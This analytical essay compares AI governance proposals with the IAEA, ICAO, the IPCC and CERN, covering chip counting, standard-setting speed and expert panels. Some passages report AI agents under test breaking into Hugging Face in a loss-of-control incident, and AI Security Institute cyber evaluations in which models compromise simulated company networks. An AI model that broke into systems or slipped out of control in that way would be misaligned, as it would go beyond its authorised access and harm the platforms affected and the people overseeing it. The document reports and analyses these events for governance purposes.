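A count of a company's chips sets an upper limit on how much computing it can do. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the American reporting threshold in 2024, would occupy about 8,000 chips for a year if each could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and spent 40% of that capacity on useful work. An inspector who knew that a company had only 500 of these chips could rule out that it had done the run alone within a year. If the company had 20,000, the inspector would know that it could have done the run, but not whether it had.

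Those 8,000 chips are the nearest thing in AI to a significant quantity. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the number of chips needed for a given level of AI performance can change. If the computing required falls tenfold every two years, as in the estimate that Ho and colleagues cite, 800 chips would be enough after two years and 80 after four, even without faster chips. An agency's fixed threshold would soon be too high.

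Belfield acknowledges that his scenarios would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues design their proposal to deal with this problem. They want an expert panel to revise the computing threshold quickly, and they suggest lowering it whenever a model matches earlier performance on a broad set of tests with less computing, though they leave open which tests to use.

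#### Running and copying models

Inspectors can learn less about existing models by counting chips. Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and the same chips can do either. A registry could limit how many copies a company runs at once, and perhaps prevent use on a very large scale, but it could not show which model was running or what people were using it for.

Counting chips cannot show whether a model has been copied. Material accounting works because matter is conserved, so plutonium that turns up in one place must have left another. Someone who steals a model leaves the original and every chip in place, so an inspector's count would find nothing missing. Preventing theft requires security rather than accounting, and Belfield does propose stricter security requirements for developers.

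#### Smuggled chips

Even the count of chips is incomplete. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told a US Senate hearing that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. If the largest seller has only recently accepted that this happens, it is unlikely to know how many chips have gone missing. A registry would help with future sales, but someone would still have to find the chips that have already left the legal market, and they can't be detected by radiation as nuclear material can. A very large data centre draws a conspicuous amount of electricity, but a few hundred chips in a warehouse do not.

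#### Did the IAEA cause the reliance on counting?

There is a good case for relying on chips that does not depend on the IAEA, even though it looks like precedent bias when authors who admire a system for counting uranium propose counting chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a computing threshold to tests of dangerous capabilities because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of, and because a threshold lets governments act before a risky model exists. They also draw on chemical weapons inspections, export controls, taxation and the fight against money laundering. An author who had never heard of the IAEA might well notice that chips are the one scarce physical input to AI.

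These proposals also go beyond what the IAEA does. Belfield's international agency would start by evaluating models, and he expects that national regulators could eventually block the release of a model that fails independent tests. Even if the IAEA's example narrowed his thinking, he still added the function that nuclear material accounting most obviously lacks.

### Hatz's defence of the comparison

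Hatz gives the fullest defence of the nuclear comparison. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, using terms such as "IAEA", "arms control" and "atoms for peace" together with "artificial intelligence". She also checked the reference lists of the works she selected. She included only works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear field. She excluded works that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or proposed extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI.

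The 43 remaining works fall into four groups: the early years of nuclear technology, international security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. "The nuclear analogy" therefore covers much more than the IAEA. Some works study physicists' attempts in the late 1930s to keep fission research secret, and others study liability rules for nuclear power stations.

The authors acknowledge that AI differs from nuclear technology in the ways critics usually mention, namely its intangibility, speed and private ownership. They add that states have no shared view of AI's dangers comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima, and they expect serious trouble with verification. Many writers on institutions conclude that copying any single organisation would be a mistake.

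Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity. Authors can learn from it which policies to avoid, use it to make drastic ideas respectable, or borrow concepts from it. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", the idea that rival states might hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. The lessons about what to avoid can be political as well as technical. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it, in one scholar's reading because it would have locked in American dominance. An AI agreement designed around one country's lead could be rejected for the same reason.

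This is a persuasive defence of careful historical work, but it is less reassuring about the step from software to hardware. Hatz describes authors who concluded that nuclear-style verification would be difficult for software and so turned to chips. They may have learned from the comparison what would fail, but it may equally have kept them looking for something to inspect when they could have asked what else an international body could do.

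She selected every work in her sample because it draws an analogy to the nuclear field, so the sample cannot show how common that analogy is among writers on AI governance. For that claim she relies on two other reviews, one of them by Maas and Villalobos. A proper estimate would require sampling proposals without regard to their precedents and counting how many cite nuclear ones. Her sample also has no comparison group of authors who used other models or none.

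### What the agency does without counting

The IAEA has other functions that depend much less on a measurable substance. In nuclear safety (preventing accidents) and nuclear security (preventing theft and terrorism), it sends advisory missions of its own staff and experts from member states to assess how a country applies the agency's standards and recommend improvements. The missions cannot compel the country, which remains responsible for its own plants. Findlay reports that they have improved states' performance over the years, but adds that standards agreed in this way tend to sink to the lowest common denominator.

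Missions of this kind would avoid much of Stewart's critique of the IAEA model. According to Hatz, Stewart objects, among other things, that AI is digital and hard to detect and that private actors play a large part in developing it. These are serious problems for an inspector who has to prove that nothing is missing, but they matter less to a visiting team that reviews how a national regulator tests models or how well a company protects its weights. Governments might also accept advice more readily than inspection.

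However, an advisory mission sees only what its host chooses to show. It could help a well-meaning regulator improve but would be unlikely to catch a government running a secret project. Advisory missions could therefore complement counting chips, but not replace it where governments do not trust one another.

Early notification requires even less measurement. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union did not announce the accident until two days later, after monitors in Sweden had detected the fallout. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident could send dangerous amounts of radioactive material across a border, the state must promptly report what happened, when and where. It must notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the agency, the countries at risk.

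The equivalent for AI would be a duty to warn other governments when, for example, someone steals the weights of a dangerous model or a developer loses control of a system. Governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident, which is harder than it was for radiation. Incidents would also be easier to conceal, because monitors in other countries can detect radiation but not a stolen model. But the duty would not require anyone to know how many chips exist. Emergency response is already one of the seven models in the Institute for Law & AI's review, so such a duty would fit at least one typology.

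The IAEA has had advisory missions and an accident-notification procedure for decades, and both suit AI better than material accounting does. Writers who invoke the agency mostly borrow its better-known inspections instead. They seem to draw more on the IAEA's reputation than on what it actually does, and if so, studying the agency more closely would have given them more to propose.

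## ICAO: standards for a technology that changes slowly

ICAO does not track a physical material, so the usual objection to it as a model for AI is about speed. Airliners stay in service for decades, so an organisation that writes rules for them can work slowly. Precedent bias would lead authors who copy ICAO to neglect the problem of fast change, because ICAO never had to solve it. However, ICAO approves a standard fairly quickly once it has a text. Most of the delay comes while experts draft the text or, after approval, while governments and airlines prepare to comply.

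### From proposal to rule

ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards, recommended practices and procedures, on matters such as pilots' licences, airworthiness and air traffic control. States have to follow a standard or report that they do not, whereas a recommended practice is desirable but optional. IFATCA's *Making SARPs*, a guide from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, describes how a proposal becomes a rule:

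1. **Proposal.** A state, an international organisation or a part of ICAO identifies a problem. The Air Navigation Commission, a group of nineteen experts whom states nominate, decides whether to take it up.
2. **Drafting.** A panel of specialists works on the text until it reaches consensus. This stage has no standard length.
3. **Consultation.** After a preliminary review by the Commission, ICAO sends the draft to states and international organisations, which normally have three months to comment. The Commission then settles the final text.
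4. **Adoption.** The Council, on which 36 states sit, votes on the text, usually in March. Adopting a new set of standards requires a two-thirds majority.
5. **Disapproval.** States have three months to object. The standard becomes effective about four months after adoption unless a majority of all member states disapprove, which has never happened in over 70 years, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*.
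6. **Application.** States should apply the standard from a common date, usually in November, about eight months after adoption.

ICAO and IFATCA both say the process takes about two years, but they measure different periods. ICAO counts from the first proposal to adoption, so the rule would apply after about two years and eight months. IFATCA counts from the preliminary review to the date of application, which leaves out the drafting.

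ICAO can move faster in an emergency. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council adopted new security standards that December, and they applied from July 2002.

ICAO relies on the knowledge of airlines and manufacturers but gives them no vote at any stage. Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* explains that they comment on drafts, and their specialists also contribute to the panels. The founding treaty, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), bars anyone with a financial interest in an international airline from representing a state on the Council, which makes the final decision.

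### Audits and access to airspace

A state that cannot or will not meet a standard must tell ICAO how its practice differs, and ICAO informs the other members. The current deadline for filing these "differences" is one month before the standard applies.

A state may lawfully file a difference, but doing so can make it harder for its aircraft and pilots to operate abroad. States have to recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. If an aircraft fell short of an airworthiness standard when its own country certified it, it must carry a list of its shortcomings and get permission from each foreign country it enters.

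*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how ICAO's auditors examine a country's aviation law, its licensing and the way it resolves safety problems. The auditors can report a "significant safety concern" if the country may be unable to oversee its airlines, airports or aircraft properly, and ICAO publishes each country's level of compliance.

Other governments impose the penalty for a poor result. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether a country's oversight meets ICAO standards, and it can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States if the oversight falls short. China and the European Union have related policies. The American assessment covers the regulator rather than individual airlines, so a well-run airline can lose access to the American market because of its government's failings.

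This gives governments a strong reason to accept help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan raised a serious concern, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to give training, and other countries donated courses.

ICAO's arrangement suits AI in one respect, since auditors can judge a regulator's competence without counting anything. Enforcement would be harder to copy, because officials can stop a foreign aircraft when it lands, while a company can sell access to a model over the internet or publish the model for anyone to download.

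### Twenty-one years of work on drones

Drones are a better test of ICAO's speed than airliners because drone technology has changed quickly. ICAO's work on drones began in April 2005, when the Air Navigation Commission asked for consultations with selected states and organisations. A study group followed in 2007, and some basic rules of the air in 2012. ICAO set up a panel on remotely piloted aircraft in 2014, and the main standards arrived over the next twelve years.

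| Subject | Adopted | Applicable | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rules of the air | March 2012 | November 2012 | 8 months |
| Remote pilots' licences | March 2018 | November 2022 | 4 years 8 months |
| Airworthiness | March 2021 | November 2026 | 5 years 8 months |
| International operations | March 2024 | November 2026 | 2 years 8 months |

The rules on international operations set out what a state needs to know before it certifies an operator. They became effective on 22 July 2024 and applicable on 26 November 2026, according to standart.aero's *Operation of Aircraft. Part IV. International Operations*. By then more than 21 years had passed since the first consultations.

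Even so, Unmanned Airspace reports that ICAO is still working on how drones should fit into ordinary air traffic and how they should detect and avoid other aircraft. When it announced the airworthiness standards, it left passenger-carrying drones for later, according to Freight News.

Coordination explains some of the delay. About 15 ICAO panels and other expert groups took part in eight rounds of consultation on international operations, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO RPAS panel approves Annex 6 Part IV*. The table also shows long intervals after adoption, when the text was settled and states and manufacturers had to prepare. Implementation is a wider problem at ICAO. A paper submitted to its Assembly in 2022 discussed why states and industry had struggled to meet some recent deadlines, and suggested that ICAO may have misjudged how hard the standards were to implement.

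ICAO could take this long partly because Article 8 of the 1944 convention prohibits pilotless aircraft from flying over another state's territory without that state's special authorisation. While ICAO was drafting its standards, any government could refuse to let a foreign drone in. AI developers, by contrast, can mostly release a model internationally unless a law prevents it. An AI body that copied ICAO's procedures without a rule like Article 8 would leave models unregulated internationally for as long as the drafting took.

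### Eight months of cyber tests

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack. The institute found that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which notes that the network had no active defences.

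On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, but it too had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The two results came less than eight months apart, which is about the time ICAO normally leaves between adopting a standard and applying it.

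The institute has also estimated the underlying trend. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the cybersecurity tasks it can complete at a given level of reliability, based on how long they take human experts. In February 2026 it estimated that this horizon, at 80% reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. If that rate continued for the two years ICAO typically needs to adopt a standard, the horizon would grow by a factor of:

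2^(24/4.7) ≈ 34

At the institute's earlier estimate of eight months per doubling, it would grow eightfold. Starting from tasks that take an expert one hour, that would mean tasks of 8 hours, compared with 34 hours at the faster rate.

Some rules go out of date more slowly than this. A standard that made developers test models for dangerous capabilities before release would have been as useful in December as in April, but one that named "The Last Ones" as the test and treated a model's failure to complete it as evidence of safety might have been obsolete before it applied. An AI body could therefore put lasting duties in its standards and leave the choice of tests to a smaller group that could change them within weeks. ICAO does something a little like this when it puts operational detail in separate procedures, which the Air Navigation Commission can approve without a Council vote.

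### The certification scheme of Trager and colleagues

Trager and colleagues borrow more from ICAO than the typologies do. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies, after checking that each country had adopted the international standards and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to them. Ho and colleagues mention in passing that countries with inadequate AI regulation might lose access to powerful systems, but Trager and colleagues (including Ho) make restrictions of this kind the main means of enforcement.

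They suggest that each country should license three things:

- the development and deployment of models trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations
- companies that train models above some amount of computing
- data centres with more than, for example, 1,000 suitable chips

Developers would submit information before building a large model, so a licence would serve some of the same purpose as Article 8 does for drones. A country without its own technical staff could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would still impose any penalties itself.

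The agreement could also require certified countries to write the trade restrictions into their own law. Governments often hesitate to punish one another because each would rather others bear the cost. Under this rule, the restrictions would apply automatically unless a government changed its law. Trager and colleagues admit that such an agreement would be harder to launch and might unravel if a few large markets left.

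Under the proposal, national regulators would deal directly with companies, so they could respond to a violation without waiting for an international decision. The organisation would revise its standards regularly and could require countries to have regulators that can adapt just as fast. Trager and colleagues also consider a private organisation or a public-private partnership instead of a UN agency like ICAO. They cite the International Organization for Standardization and the International Accounting Standards Board as models that may be more agile, but warn that private bodies lose some legitimacy in exchange for speed.

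These ideas are reasonable but less detailed than ICAO's procedure. Trager and colleagues want governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit, noting that governments negotiated the aviation convention in about a month. They set no comparable deadline for revising a standard and do not say who could block a revision. They could have copied ICAO's three-month period for objections.

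Secrecy is a harder problem for them. They expect the computing threshold to change as algorithms improve, but a company or government that learns to train a model with a tenth of the computing power has good reason not to tell an international committee, which would then keep a threshold ten times too high. They suggest that regulators could estimate efficiency from a model's test scores and the computing power it used, without seeing the algorithm. They also suggest that the organisation could consider a standard recommended by a government that kept its technical reasons secret, though they concede this would be less persuasive.

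As evidence that the approach works, Trager and colleagues cite a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite a many-thousandfold increase in passengers. This is weak evidence for ICAO in particular, because aircraft also improved greatly over those 75 years. They themselves attribute much of aviation's safety to national regulators, regional bodies and the industry.

Trager and colleagues follow ICAO very closely, but they make speed a design aim and turn to other organisations where they think ICAO would be too slow. Precedent bias would instead lead us to expect that the authors who follow ICAO most closely would be the least concerned about speed.

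### Faster procedures in shipping and ozone policy

The available precedents are not generally slow either. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), ICAO's counterpart for shipping, once had a serious problem with slowness. Under the 1960 version of its main safety treaty, the Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the member states had accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none was accepted by enough states to take effect.

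The 1974 version of the Safety of Life at Sea convention (SOLAS), which came into force in 1980, introduced "tacit acceptance". Most technical amendments now take effect on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half the world's merchant tonnage. After the attacks of September 2001, governments used this procedure for new port and ship security rules. They adopted the rules in December 2002, and the rules took effect about 19 months later, in July 2004. ICAO responded to the same attacks much faster, although the shipping rules included an entirely new code.

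The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a stronger procedure. Its parties can "adjust" the timetable for a chemical that the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus, but can decide by a qualified majority if that fails. The adjustment needs no ratification and binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notification.

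The original protocol required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, chemicals common in refrigerators and aerosols, by the end of the century. In June 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in November 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. The first adjustment took legal force after about eight months and the second after about ten.

Adding a new chemical takes longer, because it requires an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. In October 2016, the parties agreed in Kigali on an amendment to control HFCs, which had replaced many of the older chemicals but warm the climate. The amendment came into force in January 2019.

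An AI treaty could draw the same distinction. Its members could adjust a computing threshold by majority vote, much as the ozone treaty's members changed the date for CFCs, but they would need a new agreement to cover a risk nobody had anticipated. However, governments might well refuse to be bound by a vote they had lost on a technology they consider vital to their security.

These examples count against precedent bias as an explanation for any neglect of speed. ICAO has treated silence as consent since its founding treaty, and Ho and colleagues cite both ICAO and the IMO. If a typology describes international standards only as slow, it omits faster procedures used by the organisations it names. But none of these procedures shortens the drafting, which may be the slowest part for AI if experts cannot agree on how to measure a danger.

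### Accident inquiries and disputes

ICAO's treaty also provides for accident investigation, which AI typologies have mostly not borrowed. If a foreign aircraft has an accident involving death, serious injury or a serious technical defect, the country where it happened must hold an inquiry. The country that registered the aircraft can send observers and receives the findings. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists incident investigation among the strengths of ICAO and the IMO, but Ho and colleagues do not include it in their eight functions. Incident investigation would suit a fast-moving technology, because investigators can study a failure before anyone has written a standard against it.

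The other function is settling disputes, which the Council can do under Article 84 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*. A state can bring a dispute to the Council once negotiation has failed, and Council members cannot vote on their own disputes. The losing state has 60 days to appeal to an arbitral tribunal or the world court, and the decision on appeal is final.

The treaty also requires every member state to close its airspace to an airline that defies a final decision. A state that defaults loses its vote in the Assembly and the Council.

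The procedure is slow. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia in March 2022 over the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, and the Council did not rule against Russia until May 2025. Trager and colleagues propose an AI body that could close foreign markets to a country's AI industry, and such a body would probably need a faster procedure. Their outline includes no procedure for a country to contest the loss of its certificate, even though they could have adapted the one used by ICAO, their main model.

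## The IPCC: assessments that take years

The IPCC writes no rules, but it spends nearly all its time on drafting and review, which can also delay standards at ICAO. An AI panel that copied it closely would publish findings about models that companies had long since replaced. It would also inherit the IPCC's less obvious assumption that most of the evidence is in published research that anyone can read. Two expert bodies of this general kind now exist for AI, and comparing them with the IPCC can show what their founders copied and what they changed.

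### From outline to approved summary

Governments take part in almost every stage of the IPCC's procedure for preparing reports (IPCC, 2013). It begins with a scoping meeting, where participants draft an outline of the report. Governments, the IPCC's elected officers and observer organisations (outside bodies, some of them non-governmental, that the IPCC admits to its sessions) nominate these participants. The member governments then decide whether to produce the report, and agree on its scope, schedule and budget.

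The same three groups nominate authors. The officers of each working group choose from the nominees, aiming for a range of scientific views and a balance of regions and sexes. The authors assess published research and do no new research for the report. They set out competing views that have significant support and use standard terms for how certain each finding is.

Experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft. Governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to comment on the second, and governments review the summary for policymakers once more before the final session. At that session, governments "approve" the summary by discussing and agreeing on it line by line. They "accept" the long report, agreeing that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced without going through the text. As Ho and colleagues explain, any change to the summary has to be consistent with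 the long report, so governments can dispute the wording but are not supposed to overrule the scientists.

A full IPCC assessment has three volumes, on physical science, impacts and ways to limit climate change, followed by a synthesis. In the last assessment, the physical science volume had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. The whole assessment took nearly seven and a half years, from October 2015 to the approval of the synthesis in March 2023.

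The IPCC also writes special reports on single subjects, which are faster than its full assessments but still slow. It scheduled the current one, on cities, to take two years, from the authors' first meeting in March 2025 to approval in March 2027. The three eight-week review periods and the five-day approval session take up about 25 weeks, so most of the two years goes to writing and revising. An AI panel that dropped only the governments' final review and approval would save about nine weeks.

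### Six failures to agree on a timetable

Governments cause longer delays when they disagree about the schedule. The present cycle began in July 2023, and the synthesis is due in 2029, according to Keating's *Q&A* (2026) for the climate news site Carbon Brief. Some governments want all three volumes in 2028, in time for the second "global stocktake", which reviews progress under the Paris Agreement and ends that year. Others argue that developing countries need more time to review and approve the texts.

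Governments met six times in a row without agreeing on a publication schedule. The sixth meeting, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, produced four options. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes them. Under all four options, the first volume would appear in April or May 2028 and the last between September 2028 and July 2029. The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even the fastest option would deliver only one volume before then.

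Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December governments agreed on a 2027 budget but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would go on under very difficult conditions.

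The IPCC worked faster at first, publishing its first assessment in 1990, less than two years after its creation. Its early years look more useful as a model for AI than its recent ones.

### Proposals for an IPCC for AI

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman 2026) lists the IPCC among the most popular models for governing AI globally. Supporters of the model noticed early that it was slow. In 2019, Kemp and colleagues proposed an intergovernmental panel on AI that would publish an assessment every three years, with quick special reports in between. This cycle is half as long as the IPCC's, and the special reports are a faster version of ones the IPCC already published, so part of the solution came from the IPCC itself.

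Three years between assessments may still be too long. One study cited by the UN's AI panel found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow about 35 times in three years, so the special reports would provide most of the useful information.

Ho and colleagues modelled their Commission on Frontier AI more closely on the IPCC. They suggest that it aim to be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive", and offer line-by-line approval as an option if legitimacy is the main concern. They also want a clear buffer between the experts and the governments' representatives. They worry that if states nominate the experts, as they do for the IPCC, political pressure could be hard to resist, because AI has no established discipline comparable to climate science.

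Roberts makes a related objection about timing. The IPCC followed two decades of scientific assessments of climate change, so its first authors started from an agreed body of work, which would help to explain how they finished so quickly in 1990. Research on the risks of advanced AI was much thinner in 2023. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this too, and suggest that the Commission run conferences, publish research agendas and write a "conceptual framework" of shared terms, as the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity did. The Commission would then encourage research as well as summarise it. Their use of the biodiversity panel as a second precedent suggests that an author who knows several organisations can use one to correct the lessons drawn from another.

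In *Create an IPCC-like Body* (2023), Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend the IPCC model but also identify its main weakness for AI, which is access to data. Climate scientists can get most of their measurements from public satellites and weather stations, while research on digital technology depends on data that companies hold. By the definitions used here, this is an acknowledged limit.

### The UN's scientific panel

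The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Anyone can apply through an open call. The Secretary-General then recommends 40 people, giving "due consideration" to government nominees, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

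Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the first panel, according to Inquirer Plus. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative criticised "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies open to authoritarian influence.

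The panel must publish one summary report a year and can add thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed. Governments comment on its work in a dialogue with the co-chairs up to twice a year, but they do not approve its outlines, drafts or summaries. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a formula that governments took almost word for word from the IPCC.

#### What the first report found

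The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in the three months after its first meeting in March. It released the report on 1 July, and its first comprehensive one is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The preliminary report describes an "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence to make decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. It also found that:

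- AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them
- private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025
- government experts mostly see only the safety test results that developers choose to share
- no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems

Even a fast report can soon become outdated. The panel reported in July that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model had scored 74.2%. That model used tools, so the scores may not be directly comparable, but a reader who relied on the July figure would have badly underestimated the best models.

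The panel's thematic briefs are faster. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel published a brief on the incident about two months later, on 21 September, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were present together in a real system. It added that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents. A second brief, on how countries can build AI capacity, followed in November, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

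#### Why governments dropped their own role

The UN panel therefore did not adopt the IPCC's slow cycle. It also did not adopt line-by-line approval, but concern about speed was not the only reason. Bargaining between countries shaped the panel's final design as much as views of the IPCC did. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that these countries wanted governments to have a limited say in the panel's administration and more influence over nominations. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence.

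The change has drawbacks. An IPCC draft goes through two rounds of outside comment before governments argue over the summary, whereas the resolution that created the UN panel requires no outside review. The panel's members expressed "broad consensus" on their first report, but no member has to endorse every point. Governments that approve an IPCC summary line by line also find it harder to disown the findings later. The United States, which has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, voted against the UN panel's membership and has not approved any part of its reports.

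Some omissions from the resolution on the UN panel are the opposite of what precedent bias predicts. The IPCC has detailed rules for preparing reports and a protocol for correcting errors in them. The resolution contains neither, although a body that works this fast is more likely to make mistakes. Oweke attributes this to governments failing to agree on a full set of principles and settling for a vague text. In the resolution, the governments themselves also excluded military AI from the panel's remit.

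### The International AI Safety Report

The other new body, which writes the *International AI Safety Report*, is less formal. Thirty countries that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 commissioned the report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the 96 experts behind the first edition, which appeared in January 2025. The participating governments nominated advisers who commented on drafts, but the authors decided the final content.

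An interim version had come out in May 2024, six months after the summit. The authors added shorter "key updates" in October and November 2025, because important results had arrived since the first edition, and published a second edition in February 2026. Like the IPCC, they summarise research without recommending particular policies. They work without the IPCC's plenary of governments and long cycle, and they cover a narrower subject, mainly the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them.

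| | IPCC | UN panel | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Elected officers, from nominations | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The chair, with advisers from governments |
| Do governments approve the text? | Yes, the summary line by line | No | No |
| Main report | Every six to seven years | Every year | About every year |
| Faster publications | Special reports, about two years | Thematic briefs, as needed | Key updates, between editions |
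| Can it demand data from companies? | No | No | No |

Bengio connects this work. He was one of Ho's co-authors in 2023 and now co-chairs the UN panel. The Safety Report resembles the less formal panel that Ho and colleagues had suggested. The UN panel's first report repeatedly cites the second edition of the Safety Report, including for the evidence dilemma and the point about developers' test results. This helps explain how 40 people could cover so much in three months. It also partly answers Roberts, because the UN panel, like the early IPCC, had earlier assessments to build on, though only about two years' worth.

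### Research that companies keep to themselves

The last row of the table is the best evidence for precedent bias. The General Assembly told the UN panel to synthesise and analyse "existing research", which is the IPCC's method. This works for climate change because so much of the evidence is public. For AI, the panel reports that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The resolution encourages companies to give the panel money, as long as they do so publicly, but does not ask them for data or give the panel a mandate to test models.

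The brief on the Hugging Face break-in came after the independent evaluator METR had already investigated the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reported in August that about 700 agents took part. If a company refused to let an outside evaluator in, the UN panel would have no means of its own to find out what had happened. It has no equivalent of the accident inquiries that ICAO's treaty requires. Panel member Qinghua Lu looks beyond the IPCC to aviation, citing its incident reporting and independent scrutiny as practices to adapt for AI.

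Precedent is not the only possible cause. Bak-Coleman and colleagues had pointed out the problem two years before the General Assembly voted, so the negotiators could easily have known about it. They also dropped two of the IPCC's best-known features, so it is less likely that they copied a third without thinking. A power to demand companies' data would have met far more resistance than an annual report, especially from the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. The IPCC's pace was easier to fix, since governments only had to ask for shorter reports more often.

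## CERN and the absence of companies as members

The UN's AI panel depends on companies for evidence but has no formal authority over them. CERN regularly buys from companies and licenses technology to them, but only states can join it. If precedents shape proposals, as the hypothesis claims, then proposals for an AI laboratory modelled on CERN would exclude companies from membership. Some proposals for a "CERN for AI" do exclude them, but others invite them to join.

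### How CERN works

Christopher Llewellyn Smith, who ran CERN in the 1990s, describes its design in his chapter for Microsoft. Twelve governments signed the founding convention in 1953, and by 2024 there were 23 member states, all European except Israel. Each sends two delegates to the governing Council, usually a government representative and a scientist. The Council appoints a director-general, who may not take instructions from any government.

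Members pay in proportion to their national income, averaged over three years, up to a maximum share. Members that pay more do not get extra delegates, but they have more power to block the finance committee's recommendations. Since 1991 these recommendations have needed the backing of states that together pay a set share of the budget, at first 55% and later 70%. Under the 70% threshold, states that together pay more than 30% can block a recommendation.

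The convention also says that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available.

Companies take part in CERN as suppliers. CERN compares each country's share of contracts with its share of the budget. If a country pays 10% of the budget and its companies win 6% of the contracts by value, its "return coefficient" is 0.6, and any figure below 1 counts as poorly balanced. Suppose the lowest bid for a contract is 100 million Swiss francs, from a company in a well-balanced country. CERN then lets the two lowest bidders from poorly balanced countries match that price, as long as they had bid less than about 120 million. This reassures governments that some of their money will go to their own companies, and it gives companies a good reason to support CERN without giving them a vote.

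CERN has associate members, which pay a smaller contribution than full members and can attend and speak at most Council sessions, but cannot vote. While CERN was building the Large Hadron Collider, non-European countries that gave at least 15 million francs could take part in decisions about it. Only states have had these rights. Llewellyn Smith suggests that companies might become observers or associates of an AI organisation, which would extend an arrangement that CERN already uses.

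### Why companies did not matter in particle physics

European governments founded CERN because none of them could afford a large accelerator alone, and their physicists wanted to compete with the Americans, who had several. No company had a better accelerator or wanted one, since there is no market for particle collisions. CERN therefore lost nothing it needed by leaving companies out of its Council. It could also easily publish everything, because nobody can do much harm with measurements of particles such as the Higgs boson.

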